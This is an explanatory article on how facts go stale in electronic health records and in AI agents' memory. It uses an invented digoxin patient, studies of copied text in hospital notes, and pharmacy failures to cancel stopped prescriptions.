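# How AI agents come to act on stale facts, and what errors in electronic health records show

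## What makes a fact stale in a record or in an AI agent

A stale fact is a statement that was true when someone recorded it but is no longer true when someone acts on it. Hospitals have studied such facts for about two decades, because electronic records make text easy to copy and corrections hard to spread. The same problem now occurs in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software and acting on the results. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and those notes can go out of date.

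Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 78 and takes digoxin, a heart drug that leaves the body through the kidneys and becomes poisonous if it builds up. On 12 January her cardiologist prescribes 250 micrograms a day and records that dose in a note. By March her kidneys are working less well, so on 2 March her doctor phones and tells her to take 125 micrograms a day from the next morning. The doctor enters the new order in the clinic's software on 4 March. On 9 March a colleague sees her about a cough and starts the visit note by copying the January one, but doesn't update the digoxin dose, so the new note still lists 250 micrograms. The pharmacy's computer never receives the new order. The clinic also uses an AI agent to prepare prescription renewals, and the agent saved the 250-microgram dose on 15 January for later use.

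On 20 April her tablets run low and the agent starts on a renewal. It could find her dose in five places.

| Place | Daily dose | Date on the entry | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's order system | 125 micrograms | 4 March | None |
| Cardiologist's note | 250 micrograms | 12 January | Outdated fact |
| Note about the cough | 250 micrograms | 9 March | Copied fact |
| Pharmacy's computer | 250 micrograms | 12 January | Propagation failure |
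| Agent's saved notes | 250 micrograms | 15 January | Depends on what the notes are for |

### Why one dose sits in so many places

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which clinicians keep a patient's notes, orders, results and medication lists. Notes are mostly free text about a visit or a day on the ward. Orders are instructions to give a drug or run a test, results come from laboratories and scanners, and medication lists are meant to show at a glance what the patient currently takes. The US government's primer *Electronic Health Records* describes these systems as built to share information with laboratories, pharmacies, specialists and emergency facilities, so copies outside the clinic are part of the design.

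Even inside one system, "her digoxin dose" can refer to several facts. The organisation HL7 publishes FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. Its *Resource MedicationStatement* distinguishes four kinds of entry: the order, the pharmacy's supply, each dose the patient receives, and a report by the patient, a relative or a clinician that the patient takes the drug. Software can build a medication list from any of them. If Mrs Hale cuts the pharmacy's tablets in half, a supply entry of 250 micrograms and a report that she takes 125 are both true. Staff resolve such differences through medication reconciliation, comparing the recorded drugs with what the patient takes and what clinicians have ordered.

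The source of record for a fact is the system where staff maintain it and correct it first. The clinic's order system is the source of record for the dose the doctor ordered. Mrs Hale herself is the best source for what she takes each morning, since no system is the source of record for that.

Copied text is text that an author takes from elsewhere in the record and puts into a new note. Copying a whole earlier note, as the colleague did on 9 March, is called copy-forward. Templated text is text that the software fills in from other parts of the record, without the author having to select anything.

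### How an agent comes by its facts

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". For the renewal, the model starts with the clinic's instructions and the request. It produces a tool call, perhaps a search for Mrs Hale's medications. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and produces the next call, and the loop repeats until a call submits the renewal. The context is all the text the model has before it at a given step. Mrs Hale is not in the model's training data, so the model can get her new dose only from the context.

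Context is limited, and Anthropic reports that models recall its contents less accurately as it fills up, so agents cut text from it. In compaction, the model summarises a long session and continues from the summary. Another method is to clear the raw results of old tool calls, on the reasoning that the agent has little need to see them again. With a drug dose or laboratory value, the agent doesn't need the old result, but it does need to make a new call, and a summary line with a bare "250 micrograms" doesn't show that.

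Agents also save statements in a memory store, a database outside the context, and retrieve them in later sessions. Commonly, a program turns each saved statement and the question into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar wording and meaning lie close together, and returns the statements nearest the question. This finds statements on the right topic but doesn't identify which are current. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose insulin dose goes up. A search for the current regimen may return both the old and new doses.

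*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested whether measuring how close a new statement is to the old one could catch the clash earlier, when the new statement arrives. The method failed because statements that contradicted a stored fact were on average closer to it than statements that merely reworded it. Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080, for example, is a smaller edit than rephrasing the sentence. The paper instead proposes a structural rule: if two statements have the same subject and relation but different values, the newer one supersedes the older as the current value. This works for Mrs Hale's digoxin dose but less well for the relation "takes", since, as Haghifam and colleagues point out, a new drug may be an addition to the old ones.

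### Three faults, and two others that look like them

An **outdated fact** is a statement that was true on the date recorded with it but is no longer true. The January note is an example. It is still valid as history, and a doctor would need it to work out why Mrs Hale felt sick in February, but it misleads a reader who mistakes the January dose for the current one. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents, likewise says that saved memories may no longer support a current decision and still be valid as historical records.

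A fact can become stale even if nobody records anything that contradicts it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a saved train recommendation that becomes useless once the traveller's destination changes, though no later message mentions the train. The paper calls this implicit invalidation. "250 micrograms suits her" became stale in the same way when Mrs Hale's kidneys weakened, some time before any blood test showed the change.

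A **copied fact** is an old statement with a new date. The 9 March note is more dangerous than the January one because it is dated after 4 March, so the obvious defence of preferring the newest entry now gives the wrong dose. AHRQ PSNet's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, on the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, describes a real case. A 38-year-old man was in hospital after a motorcycle crash. From day 5 to day 10, his doctors' notes contained identical examinations, filled in from an earlier note, that included the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 9 a nurse recorded that he could not move his legs. A scan on day 13 found a large bleed pressing on his spinal cord, and he left hospital almost completely paralysed below the neck. Copying may not have caused the delay on its own, since the commentary on the case also cites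 a possible breakdown in communication between the nurses and the doctors. But anyone who relied on the doctors' notes would have seen six dated entries that conflicted with the nurse's.

A **propagation failure** occurs when a change made in one system reaches another late, wrongly or not at all. The pharmacy's entry is out of date, as the January note is, but people expect the entry to follow the source of record. A live prescription at the pharmacy ought to change when the order does, whereas nobody goes back to edit a January note because a dose changed in March.

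The agent's memory store could be a diary or a live copy, depending on what its designer intended. If it is a diary, the January entry is merely outdated, and the agent should not have read it as current. If it is a live copy, something should have updated the entry in March. The designer has to decide which it is, because a diary needs dates and a live copy needs a connection to the order system.

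A stale statement can also be repaired by invalidating it, which means marking it as no longer fit to act on, whether or not anyone knows a new value. Suppose the doctor had told Mrs Hale to stop digoxin and wait for another test. There would be no new dose to store, but the old one would be unsafe to use. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, similarly distinguishes an update, where one version follows another, from an invalidation, where the record stays but can no longer be used as evidence.

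Two other kinds of bad data look much like stale facts. A model may invent a dose that no one prescribed, which researchers usually call hallucination, or an attacker may plant a false statement in the memory store, which is poisoning. A stale fact has a genuine source and needs no attacker, which makes it hard to catch. Comparing a statement with its source exposes hallucination, and checking who wrote it may expose poisoning, but Mrs Hale's old dose passes both tests. In Xiong and colleagues' formal terms, a memory can be relevant to a question and faithful to its source and still be inadmissible as a basis for action.

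Copying can also spread statements that were never true. In another case from AHRQ PSNet, a man's record had for several years listed his wife's caesarean section and hysterectomy. That history had never been true of him, so it was not stale, and checking dates would not have exposed it.

### Age, valid time and recorded time

A fact's age is the time since someone observed it, and age alone doesn't determine whether the fact is stale. A blood group from a 1971 test is still right unless the patient has since had a bone-marrow transplant. But yesterday's potassium result can't be relied on this morning if the patient has been vomiting all night. This matters if the patient takes digoxin, because low potassium makes the drug more dangerous.

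Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, turns this into a formula for shelf life, the typical time until a different value replaces the present one:

τ(v, σ) = exp(θ₀ + θ₁v + θ₂σ + θ₃vσ)

Here v is how often anyone observes the thing, σ is how much its value changes between observations, and the θs are weights fitted to data. For blood group, v and σ are both near zero, so the calculated shelf life is very long. The weights also vary with the setting, because a blood pressure reading may stay current for hours in intensive care and for months in an outpatient clinic. Karhade tried the method on 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patients. Discounting all facts at the same rate did 18 times worse than ignoring time, which is a concern for any agent that simply prefers recent memories. Simulated patients are tidier than real ones, though. Another weakness is that the method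 counts a repeated value as confirmation that the value still holds, so it would count the note of 9 March as a confirmation unless the software identified it as a copy.

Database researchers distinguish two kinds of time. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as the time when it is true in the reality that the database models. Recorded time is the moment when a system stored the fact. (The glossary's term, transaction time, covers the span from storage until deletion.) For Mrs Hale's new dose, valid time begins on 3 March and recorded time is 4 March. An investigator may need to know both that she was taking 125 micrograms on 3 March and that a doctor who opened her record that day would have found 250.

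The two times also differ in reliability. According to the glossary, users usually supply valid time, while the system generates the other. The computer's clock reliably records when the entry arrived, but it can't show when the entry was true of Mrs Hale. Her safety depends on the valid time, which someone has to type in. FHIR has one field for the period when a patient takes a drug and another for the date when someone asserted this, but HL7 makes both optional.

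Keeping both times helps separate a change from a mistake. If the 250 in January had been a typo for 125, it would never have been true. *TGMS* (2026), a database design for agents, ends the old fact's valid time when the world changes, but when the entry was wrong, it ends the transaction time and keeps the error on file.

### Provenance

Provenance is the account of where a statement came from, who made it, when, and which copies it passed through. *PROV-DM*, a general model from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance as a way to judge whether data are reliable. HL7's *Resource Provenance* adapts that model to health records. It has separate fields for when something occurred and when someone recorded it, and labels for the role of earlier material, such as "revision" and "quotation".

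Such a label would show that the digoxin line of 9 March was copied from a note of 12 January, so the order of 4 March is the newest statement. Provenance also helps when copies outnumber the correct entry. Four of the five places give 250 micrograms, so an agent that went by the majority would renew the wrong dose. Xiong and colleagues warn that repetition can make a wrong fact look well supported. Here, provenance would show that all four entries come from a single prescription in January.

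Provenance shows how old a claim is and whom to ask about it, but someone has to ask whether the claim is still true. Even a perfect record of where the old dose came from leads to a real cardiologist who was right at the time.

### How far clinicians and agents are alike

Clinicians and agents may draw on the same records, so faults in those records should affect both, but the two reuse old text for different reasons. The commentary at AHRQ PSNet attributes copying largely to the burden of documentation, and notes that checking a pasted block can take longer than writing a new one. An agent carries old facts forward because its context is short and it searches by similarity, not because of paperwork. Anthropic likens a model's limited context to human working memory, but that analogy is about capacity and doesn't show that models and people make errors for the same reason.

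A doctor and an agent also differ in how likely they are to notice a fault. The doctor can examine the patient or may remember the telephone call. The agent has only the tools its designers gave it, but if one of them can access the order system, the agent can easily look up the dose again before every renewal.

Researchers can also delete one of an agent's memories and run the task again, a test they cannot do on a doctor. They may need this test because, as Wang and colleagues note, a memory can affect a model's actions without appearing in its output.

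So the comparison between health records and AI agents is safest for how facts are stored. A correction that doesn't reach a pharmacy and one that doesn't reach an agent's memory store should need much the same repair. The comparison is weaker for how the reader uses those facts, because a hurried doctor who saw both of Mrs Hale's doses, each with its true date, would probably pick the right one, and experiments are needed to find out whether an agent would too.

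## Copied text in hospital notes and the errors it carries

In Mrs Hale's record, a single copied line made the newest note wrong about her digoxin. Where researchers have measured copying, roughly half the text in hospital notes repeats or comes from earlier text. It is harder to measure how much of the copied text is wrong, and harder still to tell how much of the wrong text was correct when first written.

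Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, measured copying in an intensive care unit at Oregon Health & Science University and then looked for errors in the copied text. They studied progress notes from 2017 to 2022, the daily entries in which doctors record how a patient is doing and what the team plans to do. In this unit, residents, who are doctors in specialist training, wrote the long notes, and attendings, the senior doctors who supervise them, wrote much shorter ones.

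### How the software tells copied text from typed text

The hospital keeps its records in Epic, a commercial EHR. As a doctor writes a note, Epic logs the origin of every character under one of 12 categories. Grattan and colleagues merged these into three: copied, templated and direct (typed or dictated by the doctor).

Suppose the colleague who saw Mrs Hale about her cough pasted 2,000 characters of the January note, let a template add 500 characters of blood results, and typed 500 characters about the cough. The log would show that the note was 67% copied, about 17% templated and about 17% typed. Correcting the digoxin dose from 250 to 125 would have changed three characters and hardly moved those percentages. The copied share shows how a doctor put a note together, but someone has to read the note to learn whether the doctor updated the part that mattered.

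The team ran this count on 60,127 notes from 6,313 hospital stays. In residents' notes, the copied share rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the typed share fell from 18% to 9%. The notes also became a fifth longer. Over the whole period, residents' notes had a median length of 10,690 characters, or about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. Copied text made up only 5% of attendings' notes in both 2017 and 2022.

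Grattan and colleagues attribute some of the residents' copying to workload, but their figures only partly support this. They scored each resident's daily workload by the number of notes the resident had to write, relative to that resident's usual range. They then compared the scores with the notes using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Workload correlated strongly with note length (0.86), weakly with the share of templated text (0.23) and barely with the share of copied text (0.07), so residents seem to copy on quiet days too.

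### What one reviewer found in 173 notes

To look for errors, the team randomly selected 15 notes by residents from each month of 2022. They dropped seven of the 180 because the patient had left the unit that day. Epic highlighted the copied text in the other 173, and a single reviewer read it with the typed and templated text masked. Where possible, the reviewer checked each statement against a more direct source from the 24 hours before the doctor last revised the note. These sources included signed orders, radiology reports, laboratory values, consultants' recommendations and the medication administration record, in which nurses log the doses they give.

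All 173 notes contained copied text. In 79 of them, some of the copied text came from another author, and in 18, another author had written the entire physical examination. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 notes, or about three per note across the whole sample. Most of the errors (450) were in the section where the doctor assesses the patient and sets out the plan.

| Type of error | Meaning | Number | Example |
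|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Staff did something that the text leaves out | 320 | An order for ampicillin, an antibiotic, is missing from the plan |
| Commission | The text gives a different action from the one staff took | 143 | "Holding quetiapine", though the patient was still receiving it |
| Temporal | The text describes a situation that no longer holds | 58 | "Stopping dobutamine", a heart drug that staff had since restarted |

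Only the temporal errors, 11% of the total, match the definition of a stale fact, but the boundary between the categories is not sharp. The paper counts as a commission error the statement "No new imaging", which a resident had copied from a note two days old. In the 24 hours before the new note, the patient had two X-rays to check the position of a central line and a feeding tube. If the statement was true when the first doctor wrote it, it was a stale fact. The paper illustrates commission errors with a note to continue heparin after staff have stopped it, which could easily be a stale fact too.

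If every commission error were of this kind, stale statements would make up 201 of the 521 errors, or 39%. Some surely were not, because a doctor can also write down a plan that nobody carries out. Omissions make the count even less certain, because a plan copied from Monday can lack an antibiotic started on Tuesday even though it was complete on Monday. Someone would have to trace each sentence back to the day a doctor first wrote it and compare it with that day's record. Until then, 11% is better read as a minimum.

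Temporal errors were more frequent in notes with a larger share of copied text (a correlation of 0.22) and in notes written later in a patient's stay (0.15). Both correlations are weak, but they are what one would expect if copied statements go out of date as the patient changes. Commission errors did not increase with the copied share, as they should have if more copied text had simply given the reviewer more to check. The researchers tested many pairs of measures on only 173 notes, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

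Temporal errors were also less frequent in notes with more templated text. This is partly because the three shares add up to 100%, so a note with more templated text tends to have less copied text. Templates may also prevent some of these errors if they fetch the current day's values. The systematic review *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) describes how a note can show a fever among the patient's updated vital signs while the pasted examination still reads "afebrile, vital signs stable".

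No second reader checked the notes in the review, so it is unclear how much another doctor would have agreed about what counts as an error. The notes all came from one unit in one hospital. The reviewer looked only at copied text, so the study gives no error rate for typed text, and residents might make as many mistakes per page when they type.

The masking may also have inflated the number of omissions. A resident who pastes yesterday's plan and adds a line about a new antibiotic will probably type that line. If the reviewer judged the plan with the typed line hidden, the antibiotic would have looked missing. However, Grattan and colleagues point out that nothing in the record could confirm or refute some statements, such as what the patient complained of that day, so the review must have missed some errors. They did not assess whether any of the 521 errors affected a patient's care.

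### Copying at other hospitals

Doctors outside the Oregon unit also copy a lot of text. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) analysed 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians at a San Francisco hospital that also used Epic. According to a summary by the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2017), 46% of the text in a typical note was copied, 36% was imported by the software and 18% was typed.

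The conference version of that work, *How Original Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, breaks the figures down by role. Residents copied 51% of their text and hospitalists copied 48%. Hospitalists are qualified doctors who specialise in hospital patients, and those in this sample cared for patients directly. This helps explain why Oregon's attendings, who had residents to write the long daily note, copied so little. Doctors who have to write that note seem to copy more, whatever their seniority.

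The largest count comes from *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022). It covers every note that doctors, nurses, therapists and front-desk staff, among others, wrote about adult patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system from 2015 to 2020. There were more than 104 million notes on nearly two million patients, with about 33 billion words. The hospitals changed their software during those years, and the researchers looked for repeated wording instead of using logs of what the note writers did.

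Their program moved a ten-word window along each note, one word at a time. If the same ten words had already appeared in that order, either earlier in the note or in a previous note on that patient, it marked all ten as duplicate. For example, the sentence "Continue digoxin 250 micrograms once daily and repeat kidney function in three months" has 13 words, and all 13 count as duplicate if a doctor pastes it unchanged. If the doctor changes 250 to 125, every window that includes the dose fails to match, but the last ten words still match, so the sentence on its own counts as ten duplicate words and three new ones.

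By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates. Of the duplicate text, 54.1% came from the same author's earlier writing and the rest from someone else's. The method misses paraphrases, which makes the figure too low, but it also counts standard wording from shared templates, which no one pasted.

Steinkamp and colleagues report that the duplicate share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the collection starts in January 2015. If the program had no older notes to compare, it would have counted text that a doctor copied that year from a 2014 note as new. The Oregon figures cover far fewer patients, but they are firmer evidence that copying has increased because Epic's log records the pasting itself.

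Earlier estimates vary widely. Tsou and colleagues list one study that found copied material in 10.8% of outpatient notes and another that found it in 82% of residents' notes in intensive care. The studies differed in setting and in how they defined copying, from any identical sentence to a run of 40 identical words. The review also describes a check of 60 patients' charts at a veterans' hospital in which nearly 90% of the copying came with substantial edits. Much of the research measures only whether text was copied, not whether the clinician failed to update it.

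### Two patients

*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with new chest pain. The doctor saw "PE" under past medical history in his record and read this as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lungs. Once tests had ruled out a heart problem, the doctor ordered a CT scan to look for another clot and went to explain this to the patient. The man said he had never had a clot and had never taken blood thinners.

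The doctor went back through the record and found that the entry had been there for years and had reached the problem list, the summary of a patient's main conditions. The first "PE" was written nearly a decade earlier and plainly stood for "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted the letters under the wrong heading, and others had copied them into later notes. The patient came to no harm, and staff added a statement that he had never had a pulmonary embolism.

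Like the caesarean section in the husband's record, this was never a stale fact, but here the two letters were correct where they first appeared and became false when they were moved. The mistake was discovered because the patient could answer a question and someone then traced the letters back to their source.

The motorcyclist with the bleed in his spine, whose case AHRQ PSNet describes, was regaining consciousness only slowly and could not correct his doctors. Their notes repeated "moves all extremities" from day 5 to day 10, while other parts of the record changed. On day 6 a radiologist reported a little blood or fluid beside the spinal cord in his neck, with no pressure on the cord. None of the progress notes mentioned it. On day 7 a nurse recorded that he drew his legs away from a stimulus, and on day 8 that he did not. On day 9 a nurse found that he could not move his legs and added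 "team aware".

These entries show roughly when the change happened. If a doctor did see all four limbs move on or before day 5, the phrase was true then and probably became stale around day 8. After that, each new note repeated the old examination finding under a new date.

Because the software had filled in those examinations, they might have counted in Oregon as templated text, which the reviewer did not check. Templated text is only as current as its source, so a field that fetches this morning's potassium result is safer than one that fetches yesterday's examination.

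### How repetition passes for confirmation

Six real examinations of the motorcyclist that agreed would have been strong evidence. Suppose a doctor examining a patient has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly recording that the legs move. If six doctors examine the patient on the same day and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all six are wrong is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If one doctor examines the patient and the software repeats the result five times, the six entries look the same on the page, but the chance that they are all wrong is still one in ten.

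The problem is worse with a stale fact, because the first examination may have been correct. Copying its findings into the record on day 10 adds no information about the patient's condition that day. The only new observations of the man's legs came from the nurses, and a doctor who opened the record might not have seen them. The commentary at AHRQ PSNet cites research in which attendings and residents opened fewer than 20% of nurses' notes, and about 16% of the nurses' notes were never read by anyone.

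The man with "PE" faced the same problem even after his doctor had found the error. Hirschtick writes that the embolism had been "confirmed numerous times" in the record "and debunked only once", and wonders whether the next author would copy the correction or the error. Steinkamp and colleagues describe mistakes that spread through a record until nobody can correct them, because there are too many copies and no way to mark a statement as wrong. In the terms used for Mrs Hale's dose, staff could correct one entry but could not invalidate the others.

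Each author can also assume that the previous one checked the text. Hirschtick argues that signing a note by hand once meant taking responsibility for everything in it, whereas signing electronically seems to mean only that the text was copied accurately. In a survey that Tsou and colleagues cite, 83% of dermatology residents said they had copied a previous author's account of a patient's history without confirming it.

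In one case from that review, a patient on chemotherapy who had previously had a pulmonary embolism came into hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration. The admission note said that the patient should receive heparin to prevent clots, but nobody ordered it. After the patient moved to another team, doctors copied the statement for five days, presumably believing that the heparin was being given. Shortly after going home, the patient had another embolism. The statement was originally a plan, but after repeated copying it read like a report of treatment. The medication administration record would have shown that no heparin had been given. Software that marks copied text, which Tsou and colleagues recommend, might have prompted someone to check.

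### What is known about harm

Individual cases show that copying can hurt patients, but it is much less clear how often this happens. The most commonly cited figure, 2.6% of diagnostic errors, is based on about five patients.

For *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (2013), Singh, Giardina and colleagues searched 212,165 primary care visits at two American health systems in 2006 and 2007. They used a program to find patients who, within 14 days of a visit, went into hospital unexpectedly or came back for more care. Doctors reviewed samples of those records, along with a sample of other visits for comparison, and found 190 diagnostic errors. They counted an error if the information available at the first visit should have led to the right diagnosis or to further tests.

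In 14 of those 190 cases (7.4%), the clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. The reviewers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the error in five of the 14 (35.7%), or 2.6% of all 190 cases. Singh and colleagues do not describe the five cases, so it is unclear whether the copied text was stale, had never been true or belonged to another patient.

They also do not report how often clinicians pasted old notes at visits without a diagnostic error, so the study cannot show that copying raises the risk. The figure is also hard to apply to the present. The visits took place in clinics about two decades ago, and only 14 of the 190 notes contained copied text, compared with every note sampled from the Oregon unit.

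Dean (2018) misreports this number in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, writing that reviewers attributed more than 35% of the 190 errors to copying mistakes. That would be nearly 70 patients instead of five. The slip is easy to make because the original does give 35.7%, but as a share of the 14. Dean also writes that the man with "PE" received an unnecessary scan, whereas Hirschtick's account says only that the doctor ordered one. Readers have to go back to the original source for either fact, as the emergency doctor did.

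Tsou and colleagues reviewed 51 publications and called the evidence on direct risk to patients "sparse". Besides the work by Singh and colleagues, they found only one study that linked copying to clinical outcomes, which looked at advice on diet and exercise in the notes of people with diabetes. Patients whose notes contained freshly worded advice reached their blood-sugar targets sooner, but those whose notes contained copied advice did no better than patients with no recorded advice. Some of the copied sentences probably recorded conversations that never took place. If so, the copying was a sign of missing care and did not cause the poor results.

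Tsou and colleagues also examined 12 copying incidents that health-care providers reported between 2013 and 2015. None involved serious harm. Several were a different kind of mistake, such as results pasted into the wrong patient's chart.

CRICO, which insures the Harvard medical institutions, looked at five years of malpractice claims from across the United States. Few involved copying, but those that did were about 18% more likely to end in a payment than other claims involving problems with EHR use. Claims are a poor measure of how often copying harms patients, because most harm never leads to one. The higher rate of payment may partly reflect how a copied note looks to a jury, which relies on the notes as a record made at the time.

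One of those claims involved an 85-year-old woman with diabetes and nerve damage who saw a podiatrist about a blister on her toe. The podiatrist recorded that she walked regularly, in a note identical to one from five years earlier. She had since become unsteady, and her doctors had advised her to use a cane, but she disliked using it in public and had left it at home. The podiatrist fitted her with a boot that took the weight off the blister, a standard treatment. She walked to her car, fell and broke vertebrae in her back. In hospital she developed pneumonia and died. CRICO's claims manager thinks a podiatrist who had known about her poor balance might have told her to wait until she got home to put the boot on, or might not have chosen it.

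Copied text can also damage a family's trust in a doctor. Tsou and colleagues describe a doctor who began a conversation with a comatose patient's family by saying that the patient had recently had surgery. The notes had read "postoperative day 2" every day for five and a half weeks. The phrase was correct for only one day, and anyone could have predicted when it would become false. The family's trust in the doctor never recovered.

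### Why clinicians go on copying

In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students at the same Oregon university about copying text into notes. All said copying lets errors into notes, and some admitted forgetting to update what they had pasted. They still valued it, and one called it "a survival mechanism". They said it saves time, keeps a patient's story together as staff change, and gives successive notes the same layout so colleagues can find things quickly. The interviewees had volunteered, so they may have held stronger views than most.

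They also noted that copying can prevent errors, in contrast to the Oregon error count. A doctor who retypes or dictates a radiologist's report may get a word or a measurement wrong, while pasting reproduces the report exactly. Tsou and colleagues likewise warn that forcing clinicians to retype information could produce more errors. Copying is probably safer for a finished report, which describes a scan on a particular date. The risk is in copying statements about the present, such as which drugs a patient takes or whether a tube is still in place.

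*Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 100 hours of observing surgical teams at a teaching hospital. One resident had recorded in the plan that a patient's feeding tube was out, but the same note contained text from the day before that listed the tube as still in. The resident said it was tedious to check and edit that text every time. An attending told the researchers that errors in copied notes "compound upon each other", and that doctors who edited every note would spend far more time on the computer than with patients. Another attending had noticed that a note wrongly described a wound as closed with staples, but had neither corrected it nor told its author.

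Reading notes is as much of a burden as writing them. Steinkamp and colleagues calculate that a doctor who sees ten patients in a day, each with a record of median length, would have about 85 single-spaced pages to read. Few doctors have time for that, so the latest note has to contain whatever the next reader must know. In most EHRs, the main way to keep an old but important fact in view is to copy it into that note. Steinkamp and colleagues therefore regard duplication as a rational response to software that divides a record into separate documents for every visit and every author.

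They warn that a ban on copying would scatter information. They measured scatter by counting how many notes a reader would have to open to find 500 words of new text. A typical note of a telephone call has only 42 new words, so the reader would need about a dozen. The full history and examination a doctor writes when a patient enters hospital has about 800, so one is enough. The reader would also need only a few daily progress notes, but these contain a lot of duplicated text.

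Mrs Hale's record shows the trade-off. If her doctor's colleague had been unable to copy the January note, the note of 9 March would have covered only her cough, and the wrong digoxin dose would not have been repeated under a new date. But the next doctor would have had to look for her heart history in separate notes, and might have missed it. Grattan and colleagues cite research in which a ban reduced hospital readmissions, but add that bans have not proved a lasting way to curb copying.

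A newer way to reduce copying is to make new text easier to produce. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) followed 14 emergency departments as they introduced software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Copied content appeared in 9.4% of the notes that clinicians wrote with the software and in 18.3% of the others. Clinicians chose when to use it, so they may have picked visits that needed less copying anyway. The researchers did not check the drafts for accuracy, and a draft can still repeat an old dose if the patient reads it aloud from an old label.

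## Cancelled prescriptions that pharmacies went on filling

A pharmacy can keep filling a prescription at the old dose long after the clinic has changed it. When Mrs Hale's cardiologist prescribed digoxin in January, the clinic's EHR sent the prescription to her pharmacy, whose computer stored its own copy. If that copy has refills left, she can phone the pharmacy in April and collect more 250-microgram tablets. The pharmacist would see a valid prescription from her doctor and have no reason to refuse.

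The pharmacy's data is out of date because nobody told the pharmacy that the prescription had changed. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, a faulty transfer corrupted the data and made stopped drugs appear active. Research on pharmacies not being told about changes mostly concerns drugs that a doctor has stopped, but the same problem arises when a doctor changes a dose, because that means ending one prescription and starting another.

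### How clinics used to tell pharmacies

In *CancelRx*, Chui, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied the problem at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, which runs clinics and 15 community pharmacies. Until October 2017, staff there had to pass on each cancellation to pharmacies manually.

| Step | What should happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The doctor removes the drug from the clinic's medication list | A medical assistant marks it "not taking", but the doctor never removes it |
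| Request a call | The EHR puts a message in a folder that the clinic's assistants share | Some assistants did not know the folder existed |
| Phone or fax | An assistant contacts the pharmacy | The assistant is too busy, or marks the message as done without calling |
| Find the prescription | Pharmacy staff look for it in the patient's profile | They pick the wrong drug or the wrong patient |
| Deactivate it | They press a button that cancels the remaining refills | The patient has already collected the drug |

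The pharmacy rarely confirmed a cancellation, so the clinic could not tell whether it had been completed or forgotten. Many assistants chose to phone about long-term or dangerous drugs but not about antibiotics, since a prescription without refills can do little harm. That may be why cancellations got through more often for patients with several serious illnesses.

A UW Health pharmacist interviewed for *CancelRx case study* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2023) described a patient whose doctor had switched her from atenolol, a beta blocker, to a similar drug, metoprolol, because of a shortage. The patient did not realise that metoprolol was replacing atenolol. She kept asking for atenolol refills, and the pharmacy sent her both drugs.

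### How often patients received stopped drugs

Estimates of how often pharmacies fill cancelled prescriptions range from 1.5% to 8%, partly because researchers have counted different things. ACP Internist's *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013) reports on a study of long-term drugs, such as statins and blood thinners, at a group practice in Massachusetts. Doctors stopped 83,902 of these drugs in the EHR, and pharmacies still dispensed 1,218 of those (1.5%) at least once in the following year.

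*Incidence and cost of medications dispensed despite electronic medical record discontinuation* (Baranowski, Peterson and colleagues, 2015) found that 223 of 7,406 patients (3%) had received a drug after a doctor stopped it, based on data from 2012 and 2013. The rate was highest, at 5.3%, for mail-order pharmacies. The 3% is a share of patients, so it cannot be compared directly with the 1.5% figure for Massachusetts, which is a share of stopped drugs. Several later papers give a figure of 5%, which Watterson and colleagues attribute to "a 2003 study", although the paper they cite is this one from 2015. The wrong year probably comes from the journal's abbreviated title, "J Am Pharm Assoc (2003)".

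The newest estimate, 8.0%, is higher. In *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation*, Pitts, Olson and colleagues (2023) followed electronic prescriptions that clinicians had sent to their health system's own pharmacies and later stopped. In the year before the health system introduced electronic cancellations, the pharmacies sold 2,162 of 27,171 of these prescriptions within six months after they were stopped. The count began one minute after the clinician stopped the drug, so it would include patients who collected a prescription later the same day.

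### What a cancellation message has to do

CancelRx is an electronic message from the clinic's EHR to the pharmacy's software. UW Health sends these messages and its electronic prescriptions over the same network, which the company Surescripts runs.

Suppose Mrs Hale's January order has the identifier D-417, which went to the pharmacy with the prescription. When her doctor stops the order on 4 March, the EHR sends a cancellation with the same identifier. The pharmacy's software looks up D-417, deactivates the prescription so nobody can refill it, and sends the doctor a reply. If the software finds no match, a pharmacist can search her profile and match the prescription by hand. If that fails too, the clinic receives a "Denied" reply and its staff have to follow up. They also have to follow up if the pharmacy cannot receive cancellations.

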